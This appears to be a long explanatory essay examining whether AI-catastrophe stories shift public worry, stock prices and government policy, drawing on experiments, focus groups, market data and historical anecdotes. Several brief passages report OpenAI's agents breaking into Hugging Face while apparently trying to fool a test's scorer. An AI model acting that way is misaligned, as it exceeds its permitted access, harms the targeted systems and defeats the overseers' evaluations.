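The headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm. The average rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing. In the first experiment, the same headlines also slightly raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, the opposite of what we would expect if they distracted people from those harms.

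The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for an effect, and after correction it narrowly missed statistical significance. But it did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants. A rough calculation from the published *p*-value suggests that an average fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result.

People in the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. They also rated the two kinds of harm as having about the same impact, which is odd if they were thinking about human extinction. Some may have given existential harms a lower impact rating because they did not take them seriously.

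None of these ratings measures worry directly, and the item with the clearest effect is the most ambiguous. People rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi came to think this item mixed up likelihood with impact. The five headlines were also barely a story, since they had no characters, turning point or ending. People who saw none of them had less information as well as less drama.

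A bigger limitation is that ratings don't measure attention. A survey respondent can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a minister who can introduce only one bill has to choose among them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. Freire and colleagues likewise thought the result was evidence against distraction in individuals but left open whether talk of extinction diverts research money, expertise or regulators' time.

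### The same facts in more human words

A fairer test of framing would give everyone the same facts. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by varying only the language. They gave 900 Americans seven or eight pages about AI, asked for their views before and after reading, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

Most participants read about either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or systems that recommend films and products. Half of the texts described the systems in human terms. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

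The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm and whether people could lose control of it. They used Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no difference for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the other, whether AI would match human teachers.

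So a reporter who writes that the grid controller "refused" an order might not change many readers' minds with that one word. Hou and colleagues acknowledged that years of such language could still have an effect. They also didn't test different plots. Both versions of each text described the same systems doing the same things, whereas the rebellion and the race differ in much more than wording.

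Another 97 participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The result was inconclusive for the question closest to catastrophe, which was whether people could lose control of AI.

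This part of the experiment is weaker, because Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. The question about the effect on society was the same both times, so that change was probably real, although some people may have guessed what the researchers expected. The questions about safety testing were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce gloomier answers, confidence would have fallen whatever people had read. A comparison with the participants who read the neutral texts would have shown whether this happened.

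Vivid warnings had no clear effect on people who already knew the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four readings. One was an emotional scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and another was a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the contrasting readings had similar effects. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

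Field suggested that experts' views are too firm for a short text to shift. That may be right, but only 87 of the 111 experts reached the final questions, or about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, Field could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

### Studies by people with a cause

Campaigners need to know which of several messages people find most compelling. They can learn this without finding out whether any of the messages changes anyone's mind.

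Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

The method makes people choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. But it measures only relative strength, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had doubled everyone's worry. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, a very short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. People chose the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst. The extinction theme might also have done better with better-written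 messages.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say that they want to mobilise the public to support rules for AI, and that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They therefore had an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious interest in the extinction message doing badly. They attributed its poor result partly to people's reluctance to think about death, which their test did not measure.

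A live event seemed to have a larger effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers to the same questions before and after the event. Respondents estimated, among other things, the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

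The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the bands are wide, so that shift makes the rise look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 did not change. Among the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

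Kestin and Soares calculated that such a lopsided result would be very unlikely if people had been equally likely to move up or down. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but there are several others. There was no control group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one. About 180 people attended, and those who left unconvinced may not have bothered with the second survey. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of unfamiliar arguments could have lowered some people's estimates of how much they had known beforehand.

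The audience was also unusual. Its median answer before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares also had a stake in the result. He gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the study, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the company ran in July and August 2026. Groups of conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script that argued for safety rules. In July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

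For August, Engagious replaced these statements with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that participants no longer found catastrophe implausible. They also began to mention films and television programmes such as *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*.

The August script itself mentioned "science fiction" and "Hollywood", which Engagious acknowledged might explain the references. The company had also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Comparing the two rounds therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face account or establish that the incident reminded people of films they already half believed.

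The summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor. Its wording shows that the project favoured safety rules, because it calls the script in favour of AI development the "opposition" script and presents its main finding as a compelling case for such rules. Participants supported those rules in July whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaign might not need the more frightening part of the story.

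Even if the account changed people's minds, it may not have distorted their judgement, because the incident was real evidence and most of them had not heard of it.

### What science fiction contributes

In American surveys, people who watch a lot of science fiction tend to be more favourable than others towards new technology, even speculative ideas such as copying a mind into a computer. This does not show that the films made them more favourable, because people who already like technology may choose the films, or something else may lead people both to watch the films and to like technology.

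Suppose that in a town of 200 people, half have loved gadgets since childhood. Of the gadget lovers, 60% watch science fiction and 50% support mind copying. Of the others, 20% watch science fiction and 20% support mind copying. Suppose also that watching science fiction changes nobody's view, so viewers and non-viewers within each half are equally supportive. A survey of the whole town would still find support among 43% of viewers and only 30% of non-viewers. Researchers can adjust for traits they have measured, such as age and sex, but probably not for a childhood love of gadgets.

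Interviews can show how people use films when they think about AI, though they cannot settle the question either. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half afterwards. None were studying science or technology. The students described a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately discussed what they expected to happen.

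The students found bad futures easy to imagine. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being asked, including seven of the eight who thought it had not influenced them. Some described a bad future just by naming a title, such as *The Matrix*. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. The students' good futures were vaguer and closer to the present, with better healthcare, smart homes and robots that do the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter called this difference an "imagination gap".

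But the students did not expect the futures they could picture so easily. Most thought the films greatly exaggerated some truth, and that anything like them was 100 to 200 years away. A few disliked the gloom so much that they had become more optimistic about AI. So fiction may affect which futures people can describe more than which ones they expect. At least among these students, this is a problem for the step in Bostrom's argument where familiar futures come to seem probable.

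Vicsek and Pinter blamed the gap largely on a shortage of hopeful stories. But happiness may be harder to describe in detail than disaster. One student suggested this when he said that a world where everyone is satisfied has less potential for drama. If so, writers may avoid hopeful futures for the same reason that students struggled to describe them. Students in the later interviews drew less on films and more on their own experience of tools like ChatGPT, although they were not the same people as in the earlier group.

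### A disaster written for one reader

Unlike a film, an AI system can tailor a disaster story to each reader's life. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such stories in two preregistered experiments, one on cuts to science funding and one on cyberattacks against satellites. Participants told the system about themselves, then spent six or seven minutes writing a story with it about how the event would affect them. Comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same broad topic or used the system to write about an unrelated one, such as meeting a celebrity.

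The personalised stories made both risks feel closer. Their effect on what people wanted the government to do was less consistent:

| Subject | Participants | Compared with | Change in how close the risk felt | Change in policy views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 1,007 | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| | | Irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite attacks | 894 | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
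| | | Irrelevant writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

These figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspected that many people already had firm views on science funding but few had thought about satellite security. This fits their data, but they did not test it directly.

Details helped some participants and put off others. In the story about science funding, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a specialist. That wait was the second most common thing people praised and also the second most common thing they criticised. Some thought it was far too long for someone seriously ill, while others accepted the wait but not that funding cuts had caused it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The system also invented personal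 details, including, in one case, a phone call to an aunt who had died.

These findings come from participants' comments, because Ashkinaze and colleagues did not vary the amount of detail. Complaints about plausibility were also more common in the satellite experiment, where policy views changed more, so the doubtful details cannot have eliminated the effect. Still, the comments complicate the research on Linda and the invasion of Poland, in which added details made a claim seem more probable. Details may do this when they fit what people already believe, but people may reject details they can check against their own lives.

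Making a story about the future personal doesn't always make it more persuasive than facts. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested AI-written letters about climate change in a randomised study of 1,654 people. Even when personalised, the letters were no better than a factual report at increasing parents' support for climate policies or their willingness to donate.

Stories can also teach people about risks. Some people who wrote about a satellite attack realised for the first time that card payments and navigation depend on satellites. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), an experiment on medical AI, found that people who worked with stories named a wider range of harms. Those without stories mostly named three kinds: damage to health, loss of a service and breaches of privacy. The variety in their answers was equivalent to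 about five equally common kinds of harm, compared with about eight for people who read a story and 13 for those who also discussed it. The experiment did not assess how likely the additional harms were, so the wider range could reflect better foresight or just more things to fear.

### More worried, or more accurate?

None of these studies measured whether people's beliefs about AI catastrophe became more accurate, and they could not have done so directly, because nobody knows the right answer. Someone who followed the average at Harvard, for example, moved from 50.5% to 56.9%. Her expected Brier score depends on the squared gap between her probability and the true one. Her survey answers would be the same whether the true chance is 90%, in which case the talk cut the squared gap from 0.16 to 0.11, or 10%, in which case the talk raised it from 0.16 to 0.22.

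Her greater confidence would not help to tell the cases apart. Kestin and Soares reported that the audience became more confident and took this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But in experiments by Musolff and colleagues, irrelevant stories made people more confident and less accurate.

Worry and estimates of probability can also change separately. Someone who has imagined a week without card payments may worry more about satellite attacks while still thinking them as unlikely as before. Her added worry may be reasonable if she had never understood how an attack would affect her. But Ashkinaze and colleagues warned that their system could make a fabricated risk feel as personal as a real one, so a risk that feels personal isn't necessarily real.

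Researchers could measure accuracy on smaller questions. They could randomly assign people to read either a story about AI or a plain list of the same facts, then ask them how likely each of 20 events is to happen within a year. Half of the events could resemble the story and the rest be dull. If the story distorts judgement, its readers should get worse Brier scores than people who read the list, mainly because they overestimate how likely the events resembling the story are.

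A week after the August focus groups, Engagious could also have asked participants what they remembered the agents at Hugging Face trying to do. If most remembered machines turning on their makers rather than agents trying to fool a test's scorer, the account would have left them worried for the wrong reason.

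## Have stories changed what governments and markets did?

A story that doesn't change most people's opinions can still matter if it persuades one president or a few thousand traders. In several popular anecdotes, a leader watches a film or reads a novel and then changes policy. These anecdotes are hard to check because leaders act for many reasons at once, and nobody can know what they would have done without the film or novel.

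### What would show that a story caused a decision

Timing can more easily rule out a story as the source of a policy than confirm that it was. Suppose an energy minister reads a novel in March about a rogue grid controller and bans such controllers in June. The novel could be the source of the ban, but not if her department had already drafted the ban in January.

Her testimony would help. A diary entry from the night she finished the book would be stronger evidence than an interview twenty years later, when she may have told the anecdote so often that she believes it. But even an honest diary might show only that the book upset her.

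Evidence of what would have happened without the story is the hardest to get. If ministers in neighbouring countries also banned the controllers without having read the novel, the novel probably made little difference. Suppose the ban had a 60% chance of happening without the novel and a 75% chance with it, and that the novel could not have prevented a ban. Given that the ban happened, the chance that it depended on the novel is (75 − 60)/75, or 20%. A story can therefore make a decision more likely even when the decision would probably have happened without it.

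### A memo from June 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the memo, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026.

In the story, the cause is that AI works too well. Companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents, then spend the savings on more AI, which allows more layoffs. Former high earners stop spending and default on mortgages that had looked safe. Software companies also default, because their customers can now build their own programs. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* quoted the passage about DoorDash, an American food delivery company. Dozens of rivals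 use coding agents to launch apps within weeks and pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to the drivers, which destroys DoorDash's profits.

The preface described the essay as "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to explore a neglected possibility. The essay gave no probability for the scenario, so each reader had to supply one.

The essay doesn't fit the argument that stories tend to centre on villains. Every company in it acts sensibly, and nobody intends the crash. The essay makes an impersonal process gripping by naming real companies, giving exact figures and describing the disaster as if it had already happened.

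### What fell the next day

On Monday 23 February the Dow Jones index lost 822 points, or 1.7%, the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Nasdaq by 1.1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Many headlines blamed the essay. But the S&P 500 falls by at least 1% on more than 20 days in an average year, almost always without help from a viral work of fiction. The falls in particular companies are more informative:

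| Company | Fall on 23 February | Connection with the essay | Connection with that day's COBOL news |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.2% | General threat to software and services | Direct |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler | More than 9% each | General threat to software | Weak |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Singled out as a victim | None obvious |
| Apollo Global Management | 5% | Lends to companies of the kind that default in the story | None obvious |

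The figures come from Newsmax's *'AI Doomsday' Report Sparks Job Loss Fears* (2026), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, and from Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026).

COBOL is an old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM's large computers. That Monday, Anthropic announced that its coding tool could help modernise COBOL systems, work that had required large numbers of consultants. IBM's shares then had their worst day since October 2000. Some accounts, such as *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026), listed IBM's fall among the essay's effects without mentioning COBOL.

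The announcement wasn't much of a surprise either. IBM had long sold AI tools for modernising COBOL (Fortune, 2026), and investors had reacted badly to almost every new AI product for weeks. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, put the fall in IBM's shares for February at 27%. That implies they had already lost about 16% before Monday's trading, and neither the essay nor the COBOL announcement could have caused that earlier loss.

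Tariffs are the other main possible cause. The Supreme Court had just struck down many of President Trump's import taxes, and he had responded by promising a new global tariff of 15%. Investors also bought gold and government bonds that day, which they might do in response to a trade dispute, a frightening essay or both.

The timing of the London sell-off doesn't show whether the Citrini memo or other news caused it. According to FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026), the memo had already gone viral when people suddenly cited it as the reason for the mid-afternoon fall. The New York exchange opens at 2:30 p.m. London time, so any bad news from the weekend would have pushed shares down at about that time.

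People's explanations are little better as evidence, because markets move every day and journalists have to say why. Taleb gave an example in *The Black Swan*. On the day in 2003 when American forces announced the capture of Saddam Hussein, Bloomberg News first cited the capture to explain a rise in US government bond prices. Half an hour later it cited the capture to explain a fall.

### An event study that leaves the essay out

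Economists try to isolate the effect of news with an event study. They first estimate how a company's shares usually move with a benchmark, then measure how far the shares depart from that pattern around the day of the news. The abnormal return of company *i* on day *t* is

AR(*i*, *t*) = R(*i*, *t*) − (α(*i*) + β(*i*) × R(*m*, *t*))

R(*i*, *t*) is the company's actual return, R(*m*, *t*) is the benchmark's, and the constants α and β describe their usual relationship. If a company's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the benchmark, we would expect the shares to fall by 2.4% when the benchmark falls by 2%. If they fall by 8% instead, the abnormal return is −5.6%.

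Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied this method to the days around the COBOL news. Using seven software and technology companies as a benchmark, he examined eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems. Between 23 and 25 February, the service companies averaged an abnormal return of −6.4%, and the financial companies −2.6%. His results for shorter periods imply that nearly all of this happened on Monday 23 February, when the service companies lost 5.5% relative to the benchmark and the financial companies 2.9%.

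Gong attributed the falls to news about what AI can do. He did not mention the Citrini essay, which was circulating on the same day, so his study can't separate their effects. One of his results fits the essay better than the news. He reasoned that cheaper modernisation should hurt companies that sell it but might help those that buy it. The banks and payment companies would be buyers, yet their shares fell. Lenders and payment companies are among those harmed in the essay, and Gong's sample includes American Express, which the essay discussed, according to Newsmax. This evidence is only suggestive, because fear of tariffs might also have hurt lenders more than software companies.

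The benchmark could also hide an effect. If the essay had lowered every technology company's share price by 3%, including those of the seven in the benchmark, the method would have shown no effect on any of them. Gong's study is small, and he described it as exploratory.

Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), written for lawyers in securities cases, warned that AI news about one company often moves the shares of others, which can distort estimates of how much a particular piece of news moved a share price. Averaging over many events helps, because the effects of unrelated news tend to cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) averaged over the release dates of major AI models. This method can't be used for the Citrini essay, which was a single event.

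Researchers could still run a better test by matching each company in the essay with a similar one it didn't mention, then comparing how their share prices changed on 23 February. If DoorDash fell much further than other delivery companies, the essay would be the obvious explanation, since neither tariffs nor COBOL should affect one delivery company more than another. The test would give a minimum estimate of the essay's effect, because some investors may have read about DoorDash and sold its rivals too.

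On present evidence, the essay probably contributed to the falls in the share prices of DoorDash and some financial companies, but probably had little to do with the fall in IBM's. How much it contributed to the fall in the whole market is unknown.

### Were the sellers wrong?

Even if the essay caused the entire fall, the sellers may not have panicked. In the essay's story, the S&P 500 crashes by 38%. Raising the probability of such a crash by 2.6 percentage points should lower the index by about 1% (0.38 × 2.6), which is how much it fell. An investor who had never considered that AI could damage the economy by succeeding might reasonably have raised her estimate by that much.

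She might also have changed it back a day later. On 24 February Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, published a reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It opens by imitating the essay, with the real unemployment rate of 4.28% in place of the invented one. Flight found it odd that readers could apparently learn the path to mass unemployment from a hypothetical scenario when economists struggle to forecast employment two months ahead.

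He made several arguments:

- Job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year, and the share of people using AI at work every day was stable.
- New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. An AI system's ability to improve itself doesn't mean that companies can adopt it at the same speed.
- Replacing office workers would take far more computing power. As demand for it rose, so would its price, until some people were cheaper than the machines.
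- If output rises, someone must be buying it. Profits that don't go to workers still go into investment, dividends or taxes.

The first argument is about February 2026 and has little bearing on 2028. The second and third are good reasons to expect the process to take longer than two years. The fourth is the most important, because the essay described output that never circulates through the consumer economy. Krugman agreed with Flight on this point. He thought cheaper goods would leave other people with more to spend. He also thought AI could cause a recession only if those who lost from it had heavy debts and had to cut their spending sharply, and he saw no evidence of that.

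Flight overstated what the essay's scenario would require. He concluded that a lasting collapse in demand would take near-total replacement of human labour, no response from governments, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing power, but American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 without any of these. In the formal model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), the economy adjusts if new kinds of work appear fast enough and spirals downwards if they don't. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported a milder possibility, in which workers could do badly for a long time without a crash. This is known as Engels' pause, after a period in the industrial revolution when British output grew for decades while wages stagnated.

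Later in 2026, part of the story seemed to come true. The real S&P 500 peaked on 6 October, the same month as in the essay, and had fallen by 11.6% by 20 November. But the economy looked nothing like the one in the memo. According to *The 200-Day Average Broke. The Next 4 Weeks Are Critical* (Roberts, 2026), new claims for unemployment benefit were close to historic lows, and company profits were rising. *Did The Market Just Bottom?* (Taggart, 2026) carried an analysis that attributed the fall to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a report of an official investigation and a flood of new shares for sale. When Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, the index rose by 4.7% in a day. This immediate recovery makes the evidence that his departure moved prices stronger than the evidence that the essay did.

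### The Martians of 1938

Krugman asked how an essay with no new facts could rattle investors. He compared it to Orson Welles's radio play of 30 October 1938, which presented H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* as live news of a Martian invasion. In Krugman's account, thousands of Americans panicked, packed churches and fled their homes. He thought that the Depression and the approach of war had left people ready to believe bad news, and that tariffs and talk of an attack on Iran had done the same in 2026. He said only that the essay "may have played a role" in what the market did. CHRO Association's *The Blog Post That Rattled Wall Street* reports that the economist Marco Annunziata also compared the essay to Welles's broadcast.

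Historians now think the panic was much smaller than its legend. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow make this case in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic* (2013). A ratings company telephoned about 5,000 households that evening, and only 2% said they were listening to Welles. Most people who had a radio on were listening to something else, such as a popular comedy programme on a rival network. Pooley and Socolow blamed newspapers for turning scattered reports of frightened listeners into a national panic. Radio had taken much of the newspapers' advertising, and the story made radio look irresponsible.

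The academic source for the legend is *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), by the psychologist Hadley Cantril, who estimated that six million people heard the play and that more than a million were frightened or disturbed. He and his colleagues interviewed 135 people in detail, but had picked most of them because the broadcast had upset them. His count of frightened or disturbed listeners also included people who were only briefly uneasy and may not have acted on it.

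A. Brad Schwartz read listeners' letters for *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015) and found that the broadcast had truly terrified some people, though few had run into the streets. The broadcast therefore shows that a realistic story can frighten some people for an evening, but not that a story can make a nation flee.

The legend makes a good story, with a young genius, a gullible crowd and a moral. It has lasted for more than 80 years, and writers who warn against being carried away by stories still repeat it without checking.

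### Two films and a novel

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, drew about 100 million American viewers on 20 November 1983. President Reagan had seen it six weeks earlier. In his diary for 10 October, he called it "very effective" and said that it had left him "greatly depressed". Such good evidence of a leader's reaction, written on the day, is rare.

There is strong evidence that the film moved Reagan, but only weak evidence that it changed what he did. He concluded in the same entry that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. He had believed both before. In a radio address in April 1982, he said that nobody could win a nuclear war and that nobody must ever fight one. His policy did not change at once either, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast.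 He was more conciliatory towards Moscow in a speech in January 1984, but by then he also had other reasons. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and in November he had attended a sobering briefing on American plans for nuclear war. The treaty that removed the missiles came four years later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power.

The film seems to have changed few opinions among the public either. For *Before and After The Day After* (1986), William Adams and colleagues polled Americans just before and after the broadcast and found that their views had hardly changed. The network had promoted the film for weeks, so some people may have changed their minds before the first poll. But the film's supporters and critics had expected the broadcast itself to transform the debate.

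Reagan had also seen *WarGames* that year, on the weekend it opened in June. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot a few days later to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether this could happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on the security of government computers and communications.

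In this case, the question is documented and a plausible chain of events links it to the decision. But the directive came 15 months after the question, and it mentions foreign spies, terrorists and criminals, not films. President Carter had already issued a directive on protecting government communications in 1977. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers in Milwaukee was also in the news for breaking into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The directive might well have come anyway, perhaps later or in a weaker form.

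The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had warned since 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers, and officials had been able to read his warnings for 16 years. The film seems to have given Reagan little evidence that his government didn't already have, but it prompted him to ask for that evidence.

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. President Clinton read it in early 1998 and asked officials how realistic it was, as Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad recount in *Germs* (2001). In April he met a group of scientists to discuss the threat, and in May he signed new directives on terrorism and announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines against biological attack.

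The decision came only a few months after the novel, and Clinton spoke openly of his interest in the book. But the rival explanations are also stronger here than in the other two cases. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people on the Tokyo underground with nerve gas, and investigators learned that it had also tried to make biological weapons. Clinton signed a directive on terrorism that June, and Congress passed a law in 1996 to prepare cities for attacks with such weapons. During the same years, the government learned more about the large biological weapons programmes of Iraq and the Soviet Union. Preston's novel may have made Clinton act sooner and concentrate on engineered viruses, but the policy had begun before the book came out.

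In both the *WarGames* and *Cobra Event* cases, a president asked experts whether the story could happen instead of acting on it directly. That is a sensible use of fiction, but it depends on the experts. It also doesn't help with dangers that no film or novel has portrayed, because a president would have no story to prompt the question.

These examples also share a selection problem, because people remember them for the decisions that followed. Presidents watch hundreds of films, and nobody collects anecdotes about the ones after which nothing happened. If a president sees 50 alarming films in office, and new policies on the subjects of 10% of them appear within 18 months for unrelated reasons, five films will seem to have influenced policy.

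### The race story

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that stories about a race to build powerful AI could help to start one if people believe them. Even without a race, such talk could make governments less willing to cooperate or to listen to other countries' concerns. A real race would encourage developers to neglect safety, and victory could give the winner too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

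Whether the story can create the race depends on what each side wants. Suppose two governments each have to choose whether to pause or race, and the American government ranks the outcomes like this, with higher numbers better:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **The US races** | 2 | 1 |

If the US thinks China will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so pausing is better when *p* is above 50%. A story that lowers *p* from 60% to 40% is enough to make the US race, even if nothing about AI or China has changed. China will see the US racing and have good reason to race too, which will make the story seem right.

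But if the US most wants to race while China pauses, so that the 2 becomes a 4, racing is better whatever *p* is. Neither the story nor a more hopeful one would then change the decision. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning matters most if governments would prefer a mutual pause to winning.

Marcus made a similar argument about AI 2027, in which the US and China race each other. He agreed with its warning that a race would be dangerous but thought the scenario was speeding the race up. He argued that it helped AI companies raise money by making superintelligence seem close. He also thought its focus on conflict between the US and China fed the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who would then give the companies more money and power. He complained that AI 2027 never considered the US working with China.

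Marcus offered no example of an official who became more hawkish after reading AI 2027. The most prominent known reader is Vice President JD Vance, who, in Marcus's words, "claims to have read it". In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vance was unsure whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, because China might not pause as well. This is close to the reasoning that Marcus feared, and it leads to disaster in the scenario's race ending. If Vance took anything from the story, it was the premise of a race with China rather than the warning about where that race could lead.

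JD Vance seems to have seen AI as a race before AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Two months earlier, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The Chinese government had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the American government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. AI 2027 can't have started a rivalry that already existed. It could have strengthened that rivalry, but nobody has yet shown that it did.

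Roberts noted that an American rule limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Such access lets a company rent chips abroad that it isn't allowed to buy, so the rule extends the 2022 policy. An official could support it because she believes in a race to superintelligence, doesn't want to help the Chinese armed forces, or wants to close an obvious gap her predecessors left.

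Chinese companies let foreigners use their models, which is not quite what the race story would suggest. In a thriller, the rival power would keep its best technology secret, but Hugging Face was able to use Chinese models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Sharing models may still be a way to compete for customers and influence, but that competition has no end point and is less likely to make a government think it must win by 2027.

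Rivalry also does not rule out agreement. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear missiles while each was building more of them. Evidence for Marcus's claim would be something like a policy paper that became more hawkish between drafts, with a margin note about AI 2027. Vance's remark about pausing is the closest evidence so far, but before the scenario existed he had already talked about AI as something to be won.

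## When does writing scenarios improve a forecast, and what corrects the errors?

Governments and companies also pay people to write stories about the future. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five ways AI could develop by 2030, based on different combinations of six uncertain factors. GO-Science left out anything the UK government might do in response, because officials are supposed to test policies against these scenarios.

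Scenario planning means writing several contrasting accounts of the future and judging a plan against each. The oil company Shell made it famous by coping well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973, and by 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 (the largest American companies) reported using it. But Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement, and all three used students. Shell's success is weak evidence for the same reason as the anecdotes about presidents and films. Companies that wrote scenarios and were still caught unprepared have less reason to talk about it.

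### Do several scenarios make people less sure?

Most people are too sure of their estimates. According to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), when people give a range that they are 90% certain contains the true value, the range contains it only about half the time. In one of their experiments, information technology professionals were about as overconfident as students.

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker tested scenarios as a remedy for overly narrow forecast ranges. MBA students chose a business question, forecast a related quantity, such as a company's market share, and gave a range around the forecast. After using several scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker suggested that one bias was counteracting another. People's initial ranges leave out too many extreme outcomes, but a detailed story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely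 than it is.
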